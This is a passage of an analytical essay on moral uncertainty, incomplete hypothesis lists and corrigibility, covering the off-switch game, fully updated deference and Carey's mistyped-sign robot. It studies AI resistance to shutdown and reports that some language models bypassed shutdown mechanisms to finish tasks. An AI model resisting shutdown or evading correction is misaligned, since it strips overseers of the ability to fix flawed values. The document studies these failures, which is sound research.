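| Equal credences in both | Dam | −100 | 0 |

If the forest matters, hedging is worse than certainty in either theory. If the burial ground matters, hedging avoids the harm that certainty in the welfare theory would cause. A director who starts with equal credences and updates towards the welfare theory moves from the bottom row to the top. This saves the animals in one case and destroys the graves in the other.

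She cannot tell from her credences which case she is in. If the missing theory were equally likely to condemn any one of the three projects, hedging and certainty would each have a one-in-three chance of disaster. The dam is a compromise between welfare and equality, but that is no reason to expect it to be moderate in other respects.

### Truths that lie between the listed theories

Hedging does better when the correct theory combines considerations already on the list. Suppose the correct theory gives welfare weight w and equality weight 1 − w. The hospital then scores 10w, the school 10(1 − w), and the dam 6 whatever w is. The dam is best when w is between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that range it falls short of the best choice by at most 4 points, whereas someone certain of the wrong listed theory can fall short by 10.

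One of Ecoffet and Lehman's trolley problems has the same structure. The agent can push a large man into the trolley's path, divert the trolley towards two people, or let it hit a larger group. If the group has five members, these options score −1, −2 and −5 on the utilitarian theory and −4, −1 and 0 on the deontological theory. With equal credences, the averages are −2.5, −1.5 and −2.5, so MEC recommends diverting the trolley. In the experiments, agents using variance voting also diverted it when the two credences were fairly close. Someone who thinks both the number of people harmed and the way the harm comes about matter could easily agree, although neither theory ranks that option first.

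If the credence-weighted average differs from the correct score by at most ε on every available option, the option it selects scores at most 2ε below the best one, because the average can overrate the selected option by at most ε and underrate the best by at most ε. If w is 0.7, for example, the director's equal-credence average is wrong by 2 points for the hospital and the school and right for the dam. The dam, which the average selects, can therefore be at most 4 points worse than the best option, and it is actually 1 point worse. If the forest matters, the average is wrong by 106 points for the dam, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

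Because the sums are the same, this guarantee also covers a reward learner that is nearly certain of a false reward.

### Omissions that every theory shares

If every listed theory ranks one option above another, every weighted average of those theories does too. Suppose engineers could build an escape route for the forest's animals, but doing so would lower the dam's score from 6 to 5.99 on both theories. Under MEC, the director would reject the escape route regardless of her or his credences in the two theories and however many animals would drown. Adding fifty more theories would make no difference if they all counted only people.

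Harsanyi's theorem, which Hänni and Popper use to defend the form of MEC, assumes that the person accepts any ranking on which all the theories agree. This assumption is hard to dispute when the correct theory is on the list, but otherwise the theories may agree only because they all leave out the same thing.

Such lists can be narrow in machine ethics. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner for agents with several moral theories, which stakeholders can rank by priority or give equal priority. The formalism allows a theory to include many moral considerations, but each theory in the paper has only one. Effects outside those considerations cannot count for or against a plan.

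The listed hypotheses can also all have the wrong form. *Assistance games* are models in which a machine tries to maximize a person's utility function without knowing what it is. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the machine, though uncertain which utility function the person has, still assumes the person has one. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. If he was right, every hypothesis the machine considers is false, however many utility functions its designers include.

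Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show how a learner could misinterpret someone who finds some options incomparable. Companies that train language models on human preferences usually ask people to choose the better of two answers, without letting them say that the answers are incomparable. Someone forced to choose between incomparable options may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A learner that assumes complete preferences, meaning that the person can rank every pair of options, will treat the reversal as a lapse in rationality. Benavoli and colleagues therefore drop that assumption.

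### A theory without a delegate

A moral parliament is supposed to protect minorities, but it can only protect those that have delegates. In the valley, the welfare and equality delegates can each expect a score of 5 from a lottery between the hospital and the school, so they should all agree to build the dam, which gives them 6. No delegate represents the animals, and the delegates can easily give up the escape route because it benefits nobody they represent.

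Bargaining formulas also give no influence to a theory with zero credence. In the Nash product, each theory contributes the factor (uᵢ − dᵢ)^pᵢ, where pᵢ is its credence. When pᵢ is 0, that factor is 1 whatever happens to the animals. In Ecoffet and Lehman's voting methods, a credence of zero cancels all of a theory's votes.

Even a small credence can make a large difference under MEC. If the director gives 0.02 to a theory that counts the animals and 0.49 to each of the others, the hospital and the school each average 4.9 and the dam averages 3.88. This sensitivity to improbable theories, which Szabo and colleagues criticize as fanaticism, saves the forest here. In a parliament, two delegates out of 100 could stop the dam only by trading votes on other matters, because the other 98 prefer it.

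An unlisted theory can still benefit by accident. Delegates who care about the scenery, for instance, may save the forest for reasons unrelated to the animals. Having more varied delegates makes such accidents more likely, but the parliament's rules for protecting minorities do not.

### Deferring while there is more to learn

The director could also let someone who knows more than she does veto her choice. Some AI researchers hope that a machine uncertain about human values will accept such a veto voluntarily. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this idea with a robot considering an action worth U to a human. The robot's goal is to maximize U, but it does not know the value of U. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off.

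A rational human who knows U will stop the robot only when U is negative, so waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than its other options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, because the decision then gives the robot useful information about U.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) repeats Stuart Russell's example of a program deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. The program spreads its probability evenly over values from −40 to 60 for the booking. Booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If the program asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that the user will approve, and booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18.

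Neth then considers a case where the program may receive the wrong answer, because the line is noisy or the user is lying or self-deceived. In a version where the program is more confident, with values from −10 to 90, booking without asking is better if the error rate is above about 1.2 per cent. The same arithmetic gives the other thresholds in the table.

| Values the program considers | Expected value of booking without asking | Expected value of asking, with no errors | Error rate above which it should not ask |
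|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

As the program becomes surer that the user will like the hotel, it has less to gain by asking, and a smaller risk of error is enough to outweigh the gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

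Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Δ is the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative. π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot act, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done on its own. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, Δ eventually becomes negative as the posterior concentrates, because σ² shrinks towards zero while the loss from mistaken corrections remains.

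The robot should not always defer to a human. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot with a badly chosen prior will not defer to a competent adult either. Designers cannot solve this by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, since that makes it less useful, especially when it has many possible actions.

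Benavoli and colleagues prove that when the human is boundedly rational, a robot will remain under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about the human's utility. The hotel program shows that representing this uncertainty is not sufficient. Benavoli and colleagues also find that in variants of their model the human has no incentive to lie. That would remove one of the sources of misleading answers that Neth identifies, but not noise or self-deception.

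Neth also doubts that every agent would want to learn. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. But his proof assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or that has a range of credences instead of exact ones, may sometimes do better by its own standards if it avoids information. Since people often have only rough credences in moral theories, the argument for deference is weaker in ethics than the off-switch game suggests.

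### After the learning stops

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains the reward learner's failure with an AI that gives equal probability to three utility functions, A, B and C. No outcome is close to the best on all three. The AI begins to act on A, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and infers that the correct function must be B or C.

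Suppose a compromise between B and C would score 50 on whichever is correct. The programmers know which one it is and could achieve 70 after switching the AI off, so the AI should let them. But the AI might instead stay on, learn from people's behaviour whether B or C is correct, and then pursue that function alone. If it expects to achieve 95 this way, it should resist being switched off. The prospect of learning later gives it a reason to prevent a shutdown now, even before it knows which function is correct.

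Making the uncertainty permanent does not help. If people's behaviour carries no information about the correct function, their attempt to switch the AI off carries none either, and the AI has no reason to defer. Once it has learned all it can, it acts on

Σᵢ P(i) × Uᵢ

as if this were a settled goal, where P(i) is the remaining probability of function i. The director with frozen credences was following the same kind of sum. So if moral evidence runs out before it produces near-certainty, as it may when intuitions share their faults, the remaining uncertainty gives an agent following MEC no reason to accept correction.

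Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, gives a deliberately absurd example of an AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only which colour they prefer. When they try to stop it, it asks for their favourite colour. They answer "red", and it fills the universe with red paperclips. The AI was uncertain and learned correctly, but none of its hypotheses included anything people want other than paperclips.

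### Whether the prior is the real problem

Russell, who helped to develop assistance games, replies in the same post that this could happen only if the AI's prior gave zero probability to everything else people might want. An AI with a broader prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing as long as it could still learn. He adds that the prior need not include exactly the right utility function. If pursuing a slightly wrong one still gave people 99.9 per cent of the utility they could have had, they would probably be far better off than through their own efforts.

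That is true, but it specifies the error by its consequences. A utility function that gives nearly the right score to every outcome is safe for the same reason that hedging is safe when ε is small. A function that includes 999 of the 1,000 things people care about is also slightly wrong in one sense, but pursuing it could completely destroy the one it leaves out.

Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that, for any learning rule people currently know how to write down, the average of the remaining utility functions would then be very far from human values.

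Other defenders of this approach separate the two problems by assuming that the correct function is on the list. An AI might then resist shutdown because it expects to achieve 95 where people would achieve 70. If it is right, people would lose by switching it off. If it is wrong, it has misjudged something, which more capable systems should do less often. On this view, the underlying problem is a bad prior, and resistance to shutdown is one of its effects.

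Critics can accept most of this and still conclude that uncertainty has not solved the problem. People want an off switch mainly as insurance against having specified the AI's values badly. If the switch is reliable only when the prior and the error model would lead to the right values anyway, it fails to protect them when they need it. Uncertainty could still be useful while the agent is learning, particularly if researchers can improve the prior in the meantime. But the critics have the stronger case when the agent has a fixed list, because further learning cannot add a missing hypothesis to the list.

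*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how small the original mistake can be. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the formal model behind assistance games. In the paper's example, a robot can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky route is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In one robot in ten, a programmer has mistyped the minus sign as a plus, so the robot calculates that the route is worth either 2 or 54.

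The faulty robot has the right prior over θ, but it rates the risky route higher for both values. It therefore ignores the human's advice and any instruction to shut down. The result is a loss of 50 in 5 per cent of cases, or 2.5 on average. Since no run can gain more than 2, the human would do better not to use the robot. Carey concludes that an AI whose deference depended on uncertainty would have to be uncertain about "all things that could possibly matter", and that reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable.

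Neth makes a similar point about the prior. Assistance games were attractive because nobody knew how to write down the correct reward function. But if deference depends on the prior, designers have to write down a good prior instead, which is presumably just as hard.

An alternative is to make the machine defer regardless of what it believes about value. If Carey's robot always obeys a shutdown instruction, the human can tell it to take the safe route and switch it off if it disobeys. The average result is then 0.9. This works only if the robot cannot avoid the places where the human can switch it off, and in some versions of the example it has a reason to avoid them.

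Several papers from 2025 look for more robust forms of this idea. *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes modifying any goal so that an AI pursuing it will accept shutdown, even if the goal is not to maximize human utility. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adds separate utility functions for values such as truthfulness and avoiding irreversible effects, and proves that a small set of them is enough in a one-round off-switch game. Benavoli and colleagues would give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task, so that no amount of success at it could compensate for disobeying.

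Getting a machine to follow such a priority is harder than stating it. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which developers normally intend to override the rest of the input.

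The foundation's director could adopt a rule of this kind much more easily. She could let the valley's residents veto any project, regardless of her credences or what she thought of their reasons. That would protect the burial ground even if no theory on her list mentioned the dead, but it would protect the forest only if some residents cared about the animals.

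## Ways to leave room for a theory not on the list

The residents' veto works only if somebody in the valley notices what the director has missed. She could also change her list of theories, or how she divides her credence among them, so that a theory she has never heard of can affect what she builds. Some of these changes only delay a false conclusion, and the others are hard to turn into decisions.

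### Reserving credence for "none of these"

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony gave the name "catch-all" to the hypothesis that none of the listed theories is correct. Adding a catch-all makes any list complete by definition.

A catch-all can also reveal that the listed theories fit poorly, which applying Bayes' rule to those theories alone would not show. The director assumed that each of her 100 intuitions had an 80 per cent chance of being right, and the welfare theory agreed with 60 of them. Suppose she gives a credence of 0.01 to a catch-all on which every intuition was equally likely to go either way, and divides the rest equally between her two theories. The catch-all gives the whole series of intuitions a probability of 0.5¹⁰⁰, about 4,700 times the welfare theory's 0.8⁶⁰ × 0.2⁴⁰. Her credence in the catch-all therefore rises to about 0.99. A reward learner could include such a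 hypothesis too, and the robot arm did something similar when it lowered its estimate of β after a push that no listed feature explained.

But the result depends heavily on the figure of 0.5. If the catch-all had given each observed intuition a probability of 0.45, the evidence would have favoured the welfare theory by about 8 to 1. Even at 0.5, the evidence would have favoured a false theory that agreed with 70 of the intuitions over the catch-all by more than 200 to 1. The phrase "none of these" doesn't determine the right figure, because different unlisted theories would agree with different intuitions.

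Many philosophers have concluded that the catch-all is unusable because, they think, people cannot relate evidence to a hypothesis whose content they do not know. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, quotes Wesley Salmon on the catch-all's "utter intractability", but replies that people can know a lot about a hypothesis without knowing its content. Someone who receives a wrapped book and can think only of novels and poetry may still have good reason to expect something else if the giver loves experimental writing. Physicists who know how many past theories failed may expect the present ones to fail too. Ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to assess, since a person with no training in physics has no idea how well two named theories fit the evidence.

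Ethics has a similar record of failure, and MacAskill and colleagues think it would be extremely surprising if the present generation were the first to get morality even broadly right. This record is a good reason for the director to start with a credence well above 0.01 in the catch-all, but it doesn't determine how probable her next intuition would be if the catch-all were true.

The catch-all also assigns no choiceworthiness to options, a problem that does not arise for de Canson, who writes about belief rather than action. The director cannot work out how good the dam would be from a credence of 0.99 in "none of these". If she gives every project the same score under the catch-all, each total rises by the same amount, so the listed theories alone still determine MEC's ranking. In a moral parliament, the catch-all's delegates would have no instructions on how to vote.

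She could use history to guess at a score. Many past mistakes involved ignoring somebody's interests, so she might mark down any project that does something drastic to creatures her theories do not count. This would have counted against the dam, but it would have done nothing for the burial ground unless she also thought of the dead. For both reward learners and moral reasoners, the catch-all is more useful for warning that the list may be missing something than for deciding what to do about it.

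### Adding theories as people think of them

The director could instead wait until she meets a new theory and revise her credences then. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, prefer a model of this kind because they doubt that anyone can form a clear idea of all the other ways the world might be. They define a person's possibilities by the claims the person can currently consider, and let that set change. They would still allow a more modest catch-all for people who suspect they have left something out.

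Bayes' rule does not cover awareness growth. The best-known proposal for filling the gap comes from the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, who call it reverse Bayesianism. It requires people to keep the ratios between their old credences:

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

P stands for credences before the growth in awareness and P⁺ for credences after it. A and B are incompatible hypotheses that the person had already considered and thought possible. Suppose the director has a credence of 0.6 in the welfare theory and 0.4 in the equality theory. She then hears of a theory that counts wild animals and gives it 0.2, a number the rule does not determine. Her other credences should fall to 0.48 and 0.32.

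Steele and Stefánsson reject reverse Bayesianism because a new possibility can change how old evidence bears on old hypotheses. In one of their examples, a person sees their partner, who claimed to be working late, enter their best friend's house, and becomes convinced that the two are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then somebody suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. This would explain the visit, so an affair should become less probable relative to warm friendship, but reverse Bayesianism would keep the ratio of their probabilities fixed.

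Moral theories can compete in the same way. Suppose the director felt uneasy about the dam. She thought of the landowners who would profit from it and took her unease as evidence for the equality theory. Once she hears that the animals in the forest might matter, she has another explanation for her unease, so her credence in the equality theory should fall relative to her credence in the welfare theory.

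Reverse Bayesianism can even prevent a new hypothesis from getting any credence. Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* discusses Anna Mahtani's example of a guest who hears someone singing in the shower. The guest gives a credence of one half to the landlord and one half to Bob, the only tenant who comes to mind, so "a tenant is singing" also gets one half. Then the guest realizes that there could be a second tenant. Reverse Bayesianism keeps the credences in the landlord, Bob and "a tenant is singing" equal, which leaves none for the second tenant. Somebody who thought utilitarianism was the only theory that judges acts by their outcomes would have the same problem on hearing of another.

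Pettigrew looks for a better rule by applying six arguments for Bayes' rule to awareness growth. All six support the same response to evidence, but for awareness growth they support three different rules. One of these allows any new credences, and another is implausibly strict. Pettigrew concludes that people have much more freedom in responding to a new possibility than to new evidence.

This freedom affects whether moral credences should concentrate because, Vallinder argues, the usual method of moral philosophy depends on awareness growth. In that method, which John Rawls named reflective equilibrium, people revise their judgements about particular cases and their general principles to fit each other. Vallinder imagines somebody who judges that ordering steak was wrong and that saving a drowning child would be obligatory. Looking for what these judgements have in common, the person arrives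 at the principle that an act is permissible only if it maximizes happiness. They then hear of a surgeon who could cut up one healthy patient to save five others, and give up the principle.

At first, the person had no credence in the principle or about the surgeon, since they had thought of neither, so they could not have gone through this process by applying Bayes' rule. If the rules for awareness growth are weak, two careful people could therefore start with the same credences, meet the same theories and cases, and finish with different credences. Neither has to become nearly certain of anything. On Vallinder's basic definition, someone can be in reflective equilibrium with their credence split evenly among ten very different principles.

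Vallinder suggests that a person first make room for the new principle without changing their credences in particular judgements, then revise those credences later, after reflecting on the principle. Steele and Stefánsson consider a similar defence of reverse Bayesianism and reject it, because nothing would explain the change in credences at the second step. Their objection is fair in the surprise-party case, where the new possibility changes the person's mind as soon as they understand it. The objection is weaker in ethics, where people may spend years working out what a principle implies.

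De Canson thinks orthodox Bayesians can represent awareness growth without enlarging the space of possibilities. By the ordinary logic of probability, anyone who considers whether a book is a novel or a poetry collection must also have a credence that it is neither. Learning about short stories divides this "neither" into short stories and everything else. Similarly, a director with credences of 0.42 in welfare, 0.28 in equality and 0.3 in the catch-all could move 0.2 from the catch-all to the new theory about animals and leave her credences in welfare and equality unchanged.

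This is tidier than rebuilding the list each time, and it treats a new theory like any other fine distinction. But it only describes how to represent the change, so the director still has to decide how much of the 0.3 to give the animals, and whether adding them changes what her unease about the dam was evidence for.

A reward learner depends on its designer for new hypotheses, and the designer can test them only if the learner has kept the right records. Suppose the designer of the canteen learner realizes after 50 lunches that the customer may be buying whatever is cheaper. If the learner recorded prices, and the new hypothesis gives the cheaper dish a probability of 0.95 each day, those lunches favour it over indifference by about 87 trillion to one. Even with a prior of one in a million, it would be more probable than indifference. If the learner kept only a tally of soups and salads,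 the designer can't use the old lunches to test the hypothesis.

### Slowing the update or stopping it short

Other repairs leave the list alone and limit how far credences can move. Tempered updating raises every likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1. For two hypotheses, the rule becomes

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^η

Raising the likelihood to a suitable power η can correct an error model that gives the evidence too much weight. When the canteen's designer set β to 2 for a customer whose β was 1, the learner reached odds of 100 million to 1 after twenty lunches, though the evidence supported only 10,000 to 1. Setting η to 0.5 takes the square root of the learner's odds, which brings them to the correct 10,000 to 1.

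Correlated errors are harder to correct in this way, because a fixed power only slows the accumulation of evidence, while a shared fault limits the total. Alice's ten intuitions appeared to favour one theory by 4¹⁰ to 1, but were worth only 4 to 1 because a single habit of mind produced them all. Setting η to 0.1 gives the correct 4 to 1 for these ten, but ten more of the same kind would raise the ratio to 16 to 1, even though they would add no new evidence.

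Tempering does even less about a missing hypothesis. After watching the customer buy 50 lunches by price, the learner favoured indifference over a strong liking for soup by about two million to one. With η at 0.5, the odds would be about 1,400 to 1 at that point and would reach two million to one after 100 lunches. The learner still settles on the same false hypothesis and still gives the true one a probability of zero. The delay helps if somebody uses the extra time to check the list for missing hypotheses.

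A designer could also set a floor, a minimum probability for every listed value function. Under MEC, a floor can let a theory control decisions long after the evidence has come to count against it. The diner with a credence of 0.0001 in a theory that scores meat at −1,000,000 had to order the vegetarian meal, and with a floor at 0.0001, no evidence could change that.

Over repeated decisions, this drawback can be measured as regret, the total shortfall compared with always making the best choice. An agent that keeps following a refuted theory in one decision out of a hundred, and loses a point each time, is 100 points behind after 10,000 decisions and 10,000 points behind after a million. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of decisions. An agent without a floor can make such mistakes less and less often.

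This objection does not apply if people use the floor only to judge how good an outcome would be, and not in the agent's choices or training. Suppose the valley's residents could reasonably have come to accept either the welfare theory or the equality theory, depending on whom they talked to and what they read. An assessor certain of the welfare theory would score the hospital at 10 and the school at 0. With a floor of 0.2 under the equality theory, the scores are 8 and 2. These scores seem to better describe what is at stake for people whose values could have developed either way.

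This kind of floor might stop designers from taking terrible risks to make an AI choose the better of two acceptable theories. But only theories on the list can have a floor, so the animals would still count for nothing.

### Sets of credences

Someone who cannot justify an exact credence can use a set of them and update every member by Bayes' rule. If the director's credences in the welfare theory range from 0.1 to 0.9, evidence that favours it over the equality theory by 4 to 1 shifts the range to 0.31–0.97. She has avoided choosing an arbitrary prior, but MEC no longer gives her one answer. The school has the highest average when the credence is 0.31, the dam when it is 0.5 and the hospital when it is 0.97, so she needs a further rule to choose between them.

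If her set of credences in the welfare theory starts with every value strictly between 0 and 1, its range never narrows, which philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose she receives evidence that favours the theory by a million to one. A credence that began at odds of one to a million rises to even odds, and one that began at one to a trillion rises to one to a million. For any value between 0 and 1, some credence in the set ends there.

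Excluding extreme initial credences does not necessarily help. James Joyce, who defends imprecise credences, suggested that for a coin of unknown bias, every initial credence in heads should lie between two limits, such as 0.05 and 0.95. He also suggested that no credence function in the set should rule out any range of possible biases. Vallinder proves that the range of credences in heads still never shrinks.

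The proof uses beta distributions, a standard family of priors for the bias of a coin. Two positive numbers, a and b, specify each one. The credence that the next toss will land heads is

a / (a + b) before any tosses, and (a + h) / (a + b + n) after h heads in n tosses

Suppose the coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. The mean of a prior with a = 89,500 and b = 9,500 moves only from 0.904 to 0.900. For any record of tosses and any final value between the limits, large enough choices of a and b give a prior whose mean moves as little and ends at that value. Each prior in the set would eventually converge on the coin's bias, but no number of tosses is enough for all of them.

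The remedy is to exclude the priors that evidence barely moves, too. If a + b can be at most 100, the same 1,000 tosses leave a range of roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Vallinder accepts that restrictions can make learning possible again. He argues against the view that a rational person must include every credence the evidence does not exclude, because that view provides no grounds for the restriction. People who see the choice of a set as partly a matter of taste can adopt the restriction.

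Another option is to discard any member of the set that gave the observed evidence too low a probability. Vallinder objects that the result could then depend on the order of the evidence, and that a person might be left with no credences at all. For somebody worried about an incomplete list, an empty set could be an advantage, since it would be a clear sign that none of the listed theories fits. Without this rule, a set whose members all give zero credence to a theory about animals gives no such sign, and treats the animals as a single prior would.

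### Paying to find out more

Uncertainty also gives people a reason to learn before they act. MacAskill and colleagues use the standard method for valuing information to value moral information, which they define as anything that should change a person's credence in a fundamental moral claim, including an argument, an experience or an intuition. The value of such information is the expected choiceworthiness of the decision the person would make with it, minus that of the decision they would make without it.

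In the main example, a foundation has $10 million to spend. It could buy bed nets, at $100 for each extra year of healthy life, or campaign for cage-free eggs, where $100 would spare 3,800 hens a year in a cage. Its leader is 99 per cent sure that the hens' conditions do not matter, and gives the remaining 1 per cent to the view that sparing one hen a year in a cage is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The nets would add 100,000 healthy years, while the campaign's expected value is equivalent to 38,000, so she should buy nets.

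If she could find out for certain whether the hens matter, there would be a 1 per cent chance of switching to a grant worth 3.8 million years. The expected gain is 0.01 × (3,800,000 − 100,000), or 37,000 years. Real moral inquiry is less reliable, and its value drops quickly:

| Chance that the philosophical literature has the right answer | Expected gain, in healthy years | Most she should pay to consult it |
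|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37,000 | $3.7 million |
| 90% | about 23,000 | $2.3 million |
| 75% | about 3,000 | $300,000 |
| 70% | 0 | $0 |

In the last row, the information is worthless because she would buy nets whatever the philosophers concluded. The same method implies that a student who is 95 per cent sure she should favour her family over strangers could have reason to spend up to 16 years of a 40-year career on ethics, if that would settle the question.

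These calculations add up the possible gains under the theories the person already considers. An agent that is certain its list is complete therefore sees no value in looking for a new theory. The valley's director, with equal credences in welfare and equality, should value learning which is correct at 4 points, because she could then build something that scores 10 instead of 6. But she should see no value in a study of what both theories might have left out.

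Now suppose she has a credence of 0.1 that the correct theory is an unlisted one on which the dam scores −100 and the other projects 0. With the other 0.9 split equally between welfare and equality, the dam averages −4.6 and the hospital and the school 4.5 each, so she should give up the dam unless she learns more. A study certain to reveal any such theory would let her build the dam only if no such theory was correct. This would raise her expected score to 5.4, so the study is worth 0.9 points to her. Even a rough catch-all could change her behaviour a great deal, as long as she is willing to guess how an unlisted theory would score the projects.

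The same arithmetic applies to keeping options open. Suppose the director would lose half a point by postponing her choice for a year, and any unlisted theory would come to light during that year. With her credence of 0.1, waiting gains her 0.9 points, which outweighs the loss. If she is certain of her list and expects no evidence that would change her choice, waiting gains her nothing and she should start building. For much the same reason, a fully updated AI has no reason to accept being switched off, because it expects to learn nothing more from the people who could switch it off.

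MacAskill and colleagues' case for moral research goes beyond their formula. They estimate that the world spends less than 0.05 per cent of its income on working out what people ought to do, and they think this is far too little given the wrongs of earlier generations. Many people who committed those wrongs felt sure of their moral views and so would have calculated that moral inquiry had little value, which suggests that the people with most to gain from it may be the least likely to fund it.

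### Correction from outside

An agent that undervalues new theories can still benefit from them if someone else can correct it. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which it uses to train its Claude models, combines openness about ethics with a commitment to this kind of correction. Anthropic asks Claude to treat moral questions as open, much like unsolved empirical ones. It also asks Claude to spread its confidence over different moral views instead of adopting one fixed framework, and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other. This is close to the reflective equilibrium Vallinder describes, and it leaves room for theories nobody has yet listed.

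When Claude's aims conflict, however, the constitution generally puts safety ahead of ethics. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic chose this order because training is still imperfect, so a model could have mistaken views or flawed values that people need to be able to find and correct.

The robot in the off-switch game has less reason to defer as its posterior concentrates, but Anthropic wants Claude's support for oversight to hold even when Claude is confident in its own moral reasoning. A safeguard against a missing theory should work this way, because an agent that has left out a theory may be very confident. The drawback is that Claude would sometimes defer when it was right and its overseers were wrong.

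Under the constitution, Claude may disagree openly and may refuse to help with something it considers wrong. If it thinks of a consideration its overseers have missed, it can therefore tell them, but it should not deceive them or evade their control to act on it.
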